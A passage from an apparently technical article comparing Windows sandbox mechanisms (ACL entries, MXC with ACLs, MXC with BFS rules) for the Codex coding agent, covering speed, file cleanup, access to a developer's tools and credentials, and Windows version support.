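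| | Codex's elevated and unelevated modes | MXC with ACL entries | MXC with BFS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the files after a normal exit | Entries remain | Nothing, if cleanup succeeds | Nothing |
| Opening a project of 220,001 items | 220,001 items the first time | 220,001 items at the start of a run and again at the end | One rule |
| Reading the user's tools and settings | Open by default, after setup in the elevated mode | Only what the ACLs or the tool's lists allow | Only what the ACLs or the tool's lists allow |
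| Supported Windows versions | Doesn't need the new function | Windows 11 24H2 or later | Windows 11 24H2 or later, if the machine has the mechanism |

BFS rules are clearly the best of these mechanisms for lasting changes and probably the fastest. Replacing one writable folder with another means replacing one rule, however many files the folders hold. Published timings for each mechanism would strengthen the case. Unsloth's measurement shows that MXC can start quickly, but a tool call that needs only a small folder would be fast with ACL entries too.

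MXC's ACL method is the worst of the three for a large project because it combines slow passes over the files with the AppContainer's restrictions on developer tools. The file rules look identical in her configuration, so it is easy to miss that her laptop and a colleague's newer one apply them differently.

OpenAI's objection to AppContainer still applies to developer tools, since someone has to list the folders that the commands will need. MXC reduces this work with the function `getAvailableToolsPolicy`, which builds a list of read-only folders from the calling program's environment variables. Another function lists temporary folders in the same way, and the command may write to those.

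Such a list can more easily include an installed copy of Python than all the files Python will open when it runs. A build may also need a package cache in Dana's profile, her Git settings, or a library on another drive. The command can read all of these under Codex's unelevated mode, but under MXC the build can fail if any of their folders is missing from the list, until someone adds it.

In return, a tool that opens only named folders keeps Dana's SSH keys and browser data from the agent, which the unelevated mode doesn't do by default. If the tool maker opens her whole profile to avoid failed builds, she loses most of that protection.

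Two smaller limits affect particular kinds of work. A program inside an AppContainer can't call the new function, so an agent may be unable to start another sandbox that it is developing or testing. Codex's first MXC code rejected requests for a terminal, which some interactive programs need.

On Windows 11 24H2 or later, `features.prefer_mxc` is a reasonable setting to try for a project that uses a few well-known tools. A project with many tools is more likely to work in one of the older modes, though these add access control entries to its files. On Windows 10, only the older modes have any official support, because MXC's support starts with Windows 11.
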